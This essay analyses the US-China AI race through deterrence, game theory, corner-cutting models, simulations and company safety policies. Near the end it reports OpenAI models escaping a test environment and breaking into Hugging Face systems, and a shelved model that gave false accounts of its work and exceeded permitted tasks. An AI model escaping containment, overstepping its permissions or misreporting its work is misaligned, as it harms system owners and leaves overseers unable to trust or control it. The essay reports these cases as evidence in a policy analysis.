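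The sabotage could escalate from spying on the project to secretly corrupting its training runs, then to open cyberattacks on data centres and power supplies, and finally to bombing them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states can already do much of this. They want governments to agree on how such escalation would work and to build data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. If every government believed in the threat, none would gain by rushing for superintelligence.

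Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research institute, replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubt the nuclear comparison works. Under mutual assured destruction, a state threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, while under MAIM it would have to strike first, against a project it may not understand. They also doubt that sabotage would do more than delay a determined country, and they warn that a plan based on such attacks could start the war it is meant to prevent.

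David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supports the aim of deterrence but makes a similar complaint about timing. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), he argues that governments need clear, early warning signs, because they may be too late if they wait until AI is improving itself.

The evidence from Anthropic supports his concern. Even with access to the company's internal data and staff, METR could only roughly estimate the company's speed-up, and a foreign spy would rarely have that much access. It would also be hard to tell which data centres to attack if centres all over the country were doing both ordinary business and research.

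The two countries' threats aren't evenly matched either. As long as Chinese labs depend on rented Nvidia chips outside China, the United States can slow them by changing its export rules. China has no equally peaceful way to slow American labs, so it would have to choose riskier methods sooner. MAIM is probably better as a prediction than as a plan. A frightened government might behave the way it describes, and a country trying to win outright has to expect that, but MAIM gives little reason to think the result would be stable.

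### Winning the race and losing control

*The Manhattan Trap* (2024), by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that the reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. People want to win the race because they believe superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. But a system able to overpower the armies and governments of every rival would also be able to overpower the government that built it, so the more decisive the advantage, the worse it would be to lose control of the system.

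They say the same belief creates two further dangers. A rival that expects to be permanently dominated has a reason to go to war first. And if the government or company that built the system did keep control of it, that government or company would hold power that no court, parliament or electorate could check, even if the goal had been to protect democracy.

A hydrogen bomb is powerful enough to destroy its owner's cities, but it can't disobey its owner because it has no goals of its own. Katzke and Futerman's argument holds only if AI plans and acts for itself and its builders have failed to make its goals match theirs. Supporters of racing can answer that the builders might succeed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe a version of this reply: researchers learn to control advanced AI mainly by studying it, so slowing down would also slow the work on control.

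That reply works only if the leader has time to use what it learns. A country with a seven-month lead could use it for careful testing, but a government that believes step 4 will be reluctant to give up any of that time. The leader would also need to know before the end of the race that its methods worked on systems more capable than any it had tested. The Manhattan Project's scientists could test in the desert whether their bomb exploded when they wanted it to, but a country that built a superintelligence to dominate the world might not get a second try if the first one went wrong.

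## Is the competition an arms race?

The breakthrough argument concludes that a country should race, which assumes that a rival is pursuing the same goal. Calling the competition an "arms race" also assumes such a rival and implies that the goal is military. Both assumptions need checking, because a country that hurries to beat a rival that isn't racing takes on the risks of a race for no reason.

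### Four kinds of competition

In an arms race, rival states build up military power in response to one another. Under a strict test that the political scientist Michael Wallace set in 1979, two or more countries of roughly equal strength must be raising their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, each because of the other. Military spending normally grows by 4% or 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race, by Wallace's standard, it grows by more than 10% and sometimes by 20% or 25%. The usual examples are the British and German navies before the First World War and the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals after the Second.

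A race to invent something is different because it has an end. In 1876 lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for the telephone on the same day, and only Bell got the patent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think any race needs such a clear goal, and they point out that there is no "GDP race". The only goal they can find for AI is a decisive strategic advantage. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* argues that AI has a single winning point only if it crosses a threshold and then improves itself almost without limit. If progress is slower, several countries will probably get advanced AI at slightly different dates. Critics of the race metaphor argue in Lawfare that military AI has no finish line, and that a leader's discoveries leak and speed up its competitors.

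Commercial rivalry has no set end, and several companies can profit from it for decades. Great-power competition is the loosest of the four, because two states compete for influence through trade, alliances, technology and armies, with no single prize. The United States and China are great-power competitors. Whether they are also in an arms race depends on the part of AI in question.

### Military AI, frontier models and chips

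Paul Scharre, who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, applied Wallace's test in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) and found that military AI did not meet it on spending. By one estimate, the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research in 2020, about 0.7% of its budget. In October 2025, he told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that the share was roughly 1%. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* states bluntly that "AI is not an arm," and Scharre likewise objects that AI is a general technology like electricity, not a weapon.

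AI's small share of the budget is weaker evidence against an arms race than it looks, because the Manhattan Project's $1.9 billion was also less than 1% of what the United States spent on the Second World War. Growth is a better guide. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the Pentagon's AI budget request, a narrower count than the $5 billion, rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. That is 31% a year, but spending on almost any new technology grows quickly from a small base, and Wallace's thresholds apply to total military spending. China's official defence budget has lately grown by about 7% a year. In January 2026 Trump called for an American budget of $1.5 trillion in 2027, about 50% more than in 2026. That increase would pass Wallace's threshold on the American side, though most of the money would buy things other than AI.

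Scharre prefers to call the situation a security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. But he also gives the best argument for calling it an arms race, the term he rejects. If one side lets machines make battlefield decisions because they are faster, the other may have to do the same, even if the machines decide badly. Both sides then have less control over a war, and neither has gained an advantage. Scharre calls this a possible "arms race in speed". Biologists use the term in the same way for predators and prey that keep getting faster because of each other. Such a race needn't cost much money.

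Private companies build frontier models, mostly for civilian customers. A working paper from the Hoover Institution (2026) describes two races at once, one among about five companies and one between the two superpowers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the second one. They argue that, unlike in the nuclear arms race, governments put relatively little money into frontier models, researchers still move between countries, and many developers publish their models' parameters. Yet a model that is good at writing software is also good at breaking into it, so companies competing for customers add to their countries' military power whether or not their governments asked them to. The competition is therefore best described as a commercial rivalry with military side effects.

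The competition comes closest to an arms race in chips, where the two governments are reacting to each other. After the United States imposed sanctions on the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, Xi told leading scientists that core technologies could not be "obtained, bought, or begged for", according to Graylin and colleagues. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that American worries about the misuse of AI narrowed in 2021 and 2022 to the fear that China might reach AGI first, which led to the chip export controls of October 2022. China has since restricted exports of the rare-earth metals that American manufacturers need. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* calls this a "snowball effect" and warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait.

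It is an odd arms race, though. America's main move has been to deny chips to China, and it hasn't done so consistently. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that Washington has repeatedly loosened the controls, for example by letting Nvidia ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Governments in an arms race rarely sell each other their best parts. (Britain did sell jet engines to the Soviet Union in 1946, and its pilots later met copies of them in MiG-15 fighters over Korea.)

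### What each side is trying to win

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, makes the best-known case that only the American side is racing. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that the story of China racing America to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors", as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces the core of his argument, which is that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, and that the existing race to AGI is mainly among American companies.

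Many of the people who describe AI competition as an arms race stand to gain from that description. According to the New Yorker, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. Transformer reports that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Self-interested claims can still be true, so judging this one requires looking at what China is doing.

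Beijing's main AI policy is "AI+" (人工智能+), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in August 2025 and modeled on the 2015 "Internet+" policy. It aims to spread AI through the economy, and its headline targets are for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The policy covers science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation. AGI and superintelligence do not appear in it. People's Daily reports that eighteen provincial-level governments have written AI+ measures into their own five-year plans, and that Henan, for example, wants immersive AI tourism at its scenic spots and museums. The same article opens by calling AI a new focus of international competition, so Chinese officials do think they are competing, though they don't usually describe AGI as the goal.

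China's five-year plan of March 2026 does include a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which sounds less momentous. In The Wire China, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke report that most of the government's influential advisers doubt that AGI is close, and that there is no sign of a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's compute, which a serious state bid for AGI would require.

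The companies are more ambitious. Tang Jie of Zhipu said that failing to reach the summit is failure, and in September 2025 Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, described AGI as only the beginning and superintelligence as the goal. But Graylin and colleagues found that Chinese labs generally take AGI to mean AI "smart enough to do human work", and treat it as one long-term aim among several. The labs also have far less money than American ones. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion by this spring, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. Spending is an imperfect guide, since some state-backed scientists, such as those in the CSET study of Wuhan, hope to reach AGI without giant language models.

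The evidence comes from fewer independent observers than there are publications. The Transformer article's author has written a paper with Ó hÉigeartaigh, and Loke contributed to both The Wire China's article and the report by Graylin and colleagues. Still, much of their case depends on published plans that anyone can read.

American aims have changed more than China's. Under President Biden, several senior officials believed that AGI might come soon and give lasting dominance to whoever built it first. In Trump's second term, Transformer reports, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that AGI would arrive soon as a harmful distraction that events had all but disproved. David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, said winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* explains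 that a country preparing for a war with AI weapons should guard its technology, while one seeking economic victory should try to sell it.

By Sacks's definition, the two countries want the same thing, because Xi's strategy of open models is also a bid to have other countries build on Chinese technology. But they are competing for market share, and several suppliers can share a market. Trump now uses "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, so the name of his "Super Intelligence Force" of October 2026 doesn't necessarily mean a return to the Biden view.

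### How quickly Chinese aims could change

A reader in Washington could accept all this and still worry, because China's published plans can't rule out a secret military effort. Stalin had known about the American bomb project since at least 1942, but he gave Soviet physicists only modest support until the United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945. By 20 August he had set up a crash programme under his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria. If Xi made an equally sudden decision, he would have more to work with than Stalin did. Chinese labs are only months behind the frontier, DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, is likely to expand its production of advanced chips. A crash programme could also use the data centres that AI+ requires.

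A Chinese bid for the frontier would be hard to hide, however. China is short of chips, so a state project that gathered enough of them would leave companies such as Moonshot with fewer. Other signs would be an end to open-weight releases or tighter limits on researchers' travel. Some of this may have begun, as Reuters has reported that China told its AI leaders to avoid visiting the United States. Beijing may yet limit exports of its best models. But lab leaders told Graylin in July 2026 that they had felt no pressure to stop publishing.

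In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear determined to race to superintelligence, but they warned that it might feel compelled to if the American account of the competition became widely accepted. China looks like a capable competitor that could start racing but has not done so yet.

### When racing is the best move

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to work out how a country should respond to such a rival. Each country either races or holds back. The table shows their version of the case for racing, with the United States and China in place of their "agents". The first number in each cell is America's score, the second is China's, and higher is better.

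| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. America does better by racing whether China holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). China faces the same choice, so both race and score 2, although each would score 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then change one score at a time. They first lower the score for mutual racing, because racing raises the risk of catastrophe. Next they lower the score for racing alone, because winning may not bring dominance. Finally they raise the score for mutual restraint, because cooperation would have benefits of its own.

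| Scores after each change | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Racing never scores lower |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Stag hunt |

The last game takes its name from a story by Rousseau. Hunters who work together can catch a stag, but a hunter who doesn't trust the others will chase a hare instead. In this game, both countries do best if both hold back, but either would want to race if it expected the other to.

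Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that in the third row racing is no longer the "dominant strategy", the one that is best whatever the rival does. That is true only if a dominant strategy has to be strictly better in every case. Racing does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's arguments about risk and dominance therefore don't change the recommended move until they add the benefits of cooperation, which are the hardest to estimate in advance.

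In the stag hunt, the best move depends on what a country believes about its rival. Let p be the chance that the rival races. On average, racing scores 3 − 2p and holding back scores 5 − 5p, so racing is better only if p is above two-thirds. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to take only the order of their scores seriously, not the sizes. But a government that is unsure what its rival will do has to consider the sizes too, as changing one score in the final row shows.

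| Change to the stag hunt | When racing is better |
|---|---|
| None | Chance that the rival races is above 67% |
| Race alone: 3 becomes 4.5 | Above 33% |
| Race alone: 3 becomes 6 | Always |
| Both hold back: 5 becomes 3.5 | Above 33% |
| Hold back alone: 0 becomes −18 | Above about 10% |
| Hold back alone: 0 becomes 2 | Never |
| Both race: 1 becomes −1 | Never |

If a country believes that winning the race is better than peace, racing alone scores 6 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma again. Fear of losing cannot by itself make racing the best choice whatever the rival does, but if second place is terrible enough, even a slight suspicion of the rival justifies racing. If second place is merely disappointing, as in the race to the moon, a country should hold back whatever its rival does.

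The same is true if mutual racing is worse than losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise this possibility in a footnote, since human extinction would be worse than a rival's dominance. But a rival racing alone might also cause extinction, so what matters is how much danger a country adds by joining. Others dispute that joining adds danger at all. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that faster development could improve strategic stability, which would make mutual racing less bad.

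The tables also leave out how a rival would react to each choice. Suppose that, in the original prisoner's dilemma, China would race with 90% probability if America raced but only 20% if America held back. Racing then scores 2.2 on average and holding back scores 2.4, so holding back is better even with the scores most favourable to racing. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that the race story could be self-fulfilling. The argument depends on Beijing noticing American restraint and believing it will last.

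### Two races against weaker opponents

The Manhattan Project began as a race against Germany. The fear that Germany would build a bomb first was reasonable. Scientists in Berlin had been the first to split uranium. Germany also had one of the world's best physicists, Werner Heisenberg, and had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. But early in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. That June Heisenberg met Albert Speer, the armaments minister, who then funded only a modest effort to build a reactor. The United States set up the Manhattan Project two months later. German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

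In November 1944 an American intelligence team searching captured Strasbourg found papers showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American work continued, even after Germany surrendered in May 1945, ten weeks before the first test. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience, once it was clear that Germany had no bomb.

The Allies were at war with Hitler, and losing would have been so bad that even a small chance of a German bomb justified racing to build one, as in the row of the table with a score of −18. America and China are trading partners at peace, so the Allied example can't justify a race today on the same level of suspicion. But it shows that a crash programme can continue after the fear that started it has gone.

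The missile gap is closer to the present situation. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to America. American intelligence agencies soon forecast that the Soviets could have 500 such missiles by about 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, produced the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on closing the gap. In September 1961, using photographs from the first spy satellites, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25, though the true figure was probably about four.

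The United States built 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, admitted in 1967 that the country had bought more than it needed because it couldn't be sure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviets had reacted. Partly because of the American buildup, the Soviet Union gained the lead that Americans had wrongly believed it had in 1960. By 1972 it had about 1,600 launchers for long-range missiles in service or under construction, against America's 1,054.

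Rendall and colleagues see a similar pattern in AI, in which people with inside information and an interest in competition exaggerate a foreign threat. The comparison is limited because nobody in Washington could test a Soviet missile in 1960, whereas American officials can test a Chinese open-weight model soon after its release, and the best ones are capable. Americans have also underestimated foreign rivals. Washington expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, and DeepSeek surprised American investors in 2025. Outsiders know least about China's intentions, which satellites can't photograph. The nearest substitute would be reliable information on how many advanced chips China has and who controls them.

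## What racing does to safety work

The last step of the breakthrough argument is that a country should race even if this reduces safety. How much it would reduce safety depends on how developers behave when a rival is close. Safety work (research, testing, safeguards and delays meant to stop AI systems from causing serious harm) takes staff, compute and time that a developer could otherwise use to get ahead. Researchers built mathematical models of this trade-off years before there was much real behaviour to observe.

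### A model of cutting corners

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out the model that most later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. Only the winner builds the AI, and the winner's s is the chance that it does so without a disaster.

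Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e (enmity) measures how much it minds losing. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers losing as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by going slightly below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is its chance of avoiding a disaster. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore accepts defeat as long as

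s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without losing, so it has to remove the follower's temptation to cut corners. Its safety level, s, therefore depends on its lead, Δ, and on the follower's enmity, e, which is how much the follower minds losing. The leader chooses s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1. With a lead of 0.3, its safety level is 0.3 if e is 1 and 0.6 if e is 0.5. If the teams are equally capable and mind losing at all, they take no precautions and disaster is certain.

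Armstrong and his co-authors also calculated the risk when there are more teams and when teams know less. The table applies their formulas to teams with an e of 1 whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
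| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, partly because the best two are likely to be closer in capability. Knowing each other's capability also adds danger, because a team that sees a rival just behind it knows that a small cut in safety could decide the race. But if skill matters much more than risk-taking and teams know only their own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because only weak teams cut safety and with more teams a weak one is less likely to win. Also, when enmity is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

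### Luck, waiting and regulation

In this model the highest score always wins, but research also involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the team with the lower score a chance. If k is a team's score, its chance of beating a rival is

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A lead of 0.3 gives a 57% chance of winning if m is 1 and 95% if m is 10. When m is low, cutting corners on safety gains a team little, so the race is usually safer. In one worked example, letting rivals see each other's capabilities lowers the risk when m is below about 6 and raises it when m is higher. Teams take more care if they learn that they are far apart in capability, but cut corners if they learn that they are close.

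Emery-Xu and colleagues think the atomic bomb shows this effect. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries still published their results. By 1942 the American and British governments believed that more effort would reliably bring a bomb sooner, and the United States was spending heavily and keeping its work secret. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that the Americans went ahead with the first test although the physicist Edward Teller had feared it might ignite the atmosphere. That is a poor example of neglecting safety, because the scientists checked the calculation first and found that ignition was very unlikely.

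Teams in the 2013 model also choose only once, whereas states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, can wait until they understand a technology better. A follower that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, holds off unless it catches up, so a clear lead is safer than a close race. A capable and very hostile follower gambles on a technology it doesn't fully understand, because this may be its only way to win. In that case, catching up lowers the shared risk, so a close race is safer. *Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that making a risky technology safer can tempt states to use it sooner, which can cancel the benefit.

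Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when regulation would help. In their main example, ignoring safety makes developers 1.5 times as fast but gives them a probability p of losing everything. If all of them ignore safety, together they do 1.5(1 − p) times as well as if all are careful, so they gain if p is below one-third.

A single developer has a stronger incentive to skip safety work, because against a careful rival it wins the whole prize instead of sharing it. When the race is short and the prize is large, unsafe development therefore spreads whenever p is below about 0.78. Regulation helps when p is between one-third and 0.78. Below one-third, it slows developers who would do better by taking the risk, and above 0.78, most developers are careful anyway. In a long race, the income earned along the way matters more than the final prize, and careful developers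 often do better without any rules.

These thresholds are based only on the developers' gains and losses. A technology with a 30% chance of disaster falls in the range where Han and colleagues think regulation would do harm, but almost any government would want to regulate it if the disaster would also hurt the public.

### Does a shared danger hold anyone back?

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the risk of a disaster large enough to ruin every competitor does not give them a good reason to slow down. A developer would lose just as much if a rival caused the disaster as if it caused the disaster itself. The loss therefore appears on both sides when the developer compares moving now with waiting, and it cancels out no matter how large it is.

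Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different conclusion in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time while knowledge about safety advances at a fixed rate. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's capability is ahead of that knowledge. Both firms race when the danger is low, but when it is high, racing at full speed is no longer a stable outcome and they wait for safety knowledge to catch up. At intermediate levels of danger, either racing or waiting can persist, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

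The two papers differ on whether holding back reduces the danger. In one, a developer gains nothing by waiting if a rival will take the same risk anyway. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that has caught up also has reason to pause, so restraint by both reduces the danger.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide what their models can do, because a firm can then build a large lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and his co-authors found that knowledge of rivals' capabilities usually makes races more dangerous, but the teams in their model can't react to what they learn. AI companies react to each other every few weeks, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is probably the better guide to whether openness would help.

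*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies moving from AI that automates programming to AI that outdoes the best human scientists. When the companies race, they take 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a common rule limits the share of compute they put into making models more capable, they take 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. It falls much less if only one company slows down.

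The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and aren't measurements. Gan's comparison of two remedies is more useful. If the companies keep racing but raise the share of compute they use for safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to 54%. This is partly because Gan assumes that four times as much safety compute speeds up safety learning by only 50%. The result still suggests that a company could devote a large share of its compute to safety and lose most of the benefit by moving too fast to use what it learned.

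### People in simulated races

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, analysed the choices of 338 people who played a simulated race in pairs. In each round, a player could move one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely. Unsafe moves brought a larger immediate reward but raised the player's own risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

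Players were no more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, although the researchers had predicted they would be. A separate test of players' attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers explored the data afterwards, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so. In the fullest analysis, an opponent's unsafe move nearly doubled the odds.

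Players who were behind also took more risks, but the result was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis. Every player was in a race, so the experiment can't show whether the same people would have been more careful without one.

A game called Intelligence Rising is less controlled but closer to world politics. Players act as governments and companies, including the United States, China, Microsoft and Baidu, trying to build AI that would transform the world. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) collects lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The companies usually fell into a race. They stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Even when players agreed to slow down, they struggled to trust each other, and many cheated. Several teams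 often reached the goal at about the same time. When one bloc fell behind, it often used military force to stop the other from deploying its AI.

Games like this can reveal moves planners hadn't considered or ways an agreement might fail, but not how likely these are, because players face no real consequences and the designers built this game around a race, partly to make people aware of catastrophic risks. The findings also come from the recollections of the three senior facilitators. They noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic president and a Republican one, so the players' portrayals of Chinese leaders may be even less reliable.

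### What companies and governments spend

Real spending would be better evidence than games, but there don't seem to be any comparable figures for the leading AI companies' safety spending or staff. The 5% in Gan's model is an assumption. The best-known commitment is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to give 20% of the compute it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI much smarter than people. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised 20%.

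Government spending on safety work is easier to find, but it covers only a small part of that work. In 2023 Britain gave its AI taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute, an initial £100 million. In 2024 the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American counterpart, now CAISI. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI is about 1,300 times the American figure. The sums cover different periods and purposes, so the comparison shows only the difference in scale.

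The Emerging Technology Observatory at Georgetown University estimated that safety made up about 2% of AI research published from 2017 to 2022. The estimate excludes research that companies don't publish, which may now be the larger share.

Better accounts wouldn't settle what counts as safety spending. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and easier to sell, and securing its parameters against theft protects the public as well as the company's property. A company could double its reported safety budget by relabelling such work. Even a real rise in safety spending wouldn't show that competition does no harm, because spending on more capable models may have risen faster.

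By August 2026, OpenAI had lost its head of safety systems, its head of ethics and a former leader of its AI safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Axios doesn't say why each left or whether OpenAI hired replacements, so the departures aren't enough to show that the company was doing less safety work.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Companies have also written down what they will do if a rival is less careful. OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The Charter said that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it.

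By April 2025, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release, said that the company might relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had actually changed, announce the decision, and judge that relaxing the requirements wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promised to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

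Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, because it would then add little to the risk. If it did, it would say publicly how dangerous AI had become and press the US government to regulate.

Each company's reasoning makes sense if it is the only one using it, but if all of them adopt such a clause, the least careful developer can weaken everyone's safeguards. In Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment, one player's unsafe move likewise made the other's more likely. Defenders of the clauses can reply that a careful company that holds back alone will leave the frontier to careless ones, and that a known threat to match a rival's behaviour may deter the rival. The threat would work better if companies specified in the clauses exactly what would trigger it.

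Anthropic went further than these clauses in February 2026, in the clearest retreat so far. It rewrote its policy and dropped a promise to stop training more capable models if it couldn't guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to bind the company alone while competitors pressed ahead. Anthropic made the change because of competition in general rather than a particular unsafe release by a rival, as critics of racing had predicted.

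OpenAI doesn't appear to have used its own clause. In August 2026 it said it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it covers were still theoretical.

### The model that OpenAI shelved

OpenAI's behaviour later in 2026 is the best evidence against the bleakest models of the AI race. In July some of the company's own models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to OpenAI's *path to astra*, the company then paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring, and held back certain larger training runs for longer. On 28 August it restarted the large run it had paused.

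OpenAI slowed the release of a new model, Astra, because it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities, the top danger level in its framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) broke the story on 7 August. This may have been the first time a frontier developer publicly slowed a model over such abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). After a short delay, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It rated the model as critical and limited the strongest hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers (Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026).

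On 28 September the company went further and shelved its next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, and it went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, which the Wall Street Journal's original report did not name. But it was less likely to give up on hard tasks (NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*).

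In the 2013 model, a leader with a rival close behind takes almost no precautions. OpenAI had Anthropic close behind or ahead of it and still gave up a launch. Several factors missing from the 2013 model may explain why. An AI system that misreports its own work is a bad product, especially for customers who let it write software unsupervised. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and another accident could have cost it more than a late release. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios in August that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

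The decision set the company back less than it might seem, because GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and OpenAI released a successor to the shelved model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company can also keep using a shelved model internally. The episode shows that a company in a close race will sometimes accept a delay of about a month to meet its own standards. It would be much harder to accept a year's delay while a rival took its customers.

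### Which rival creates the pressure

American officials mostly mean China when they talk about the race, but the leading American companies are closer in capability to each other than to their Chinese rivals. In the 2013 model, a developer takes fewer safety precautions when its rival is closer, unless that rival minds losing much less than a more distant one would.

Suppose an American leader is 0.1 ahead of a domestic rival with an enmity of 0.5, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese rival with an enmity of 1. The leader can maintain a safety level of 0.2 against the domestic rival and 0.3 against the Chinese one, so the domestic rival sets the limit, even though the Chinese rival minds losing twice as much. With other numbers, the Chinese rival could set the limit, but a government that wants more safety work can't assume that China is the main obstacle. A rule that binds all American companies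 would reduce the pressure they put on each other, but not the pressure from abroad.

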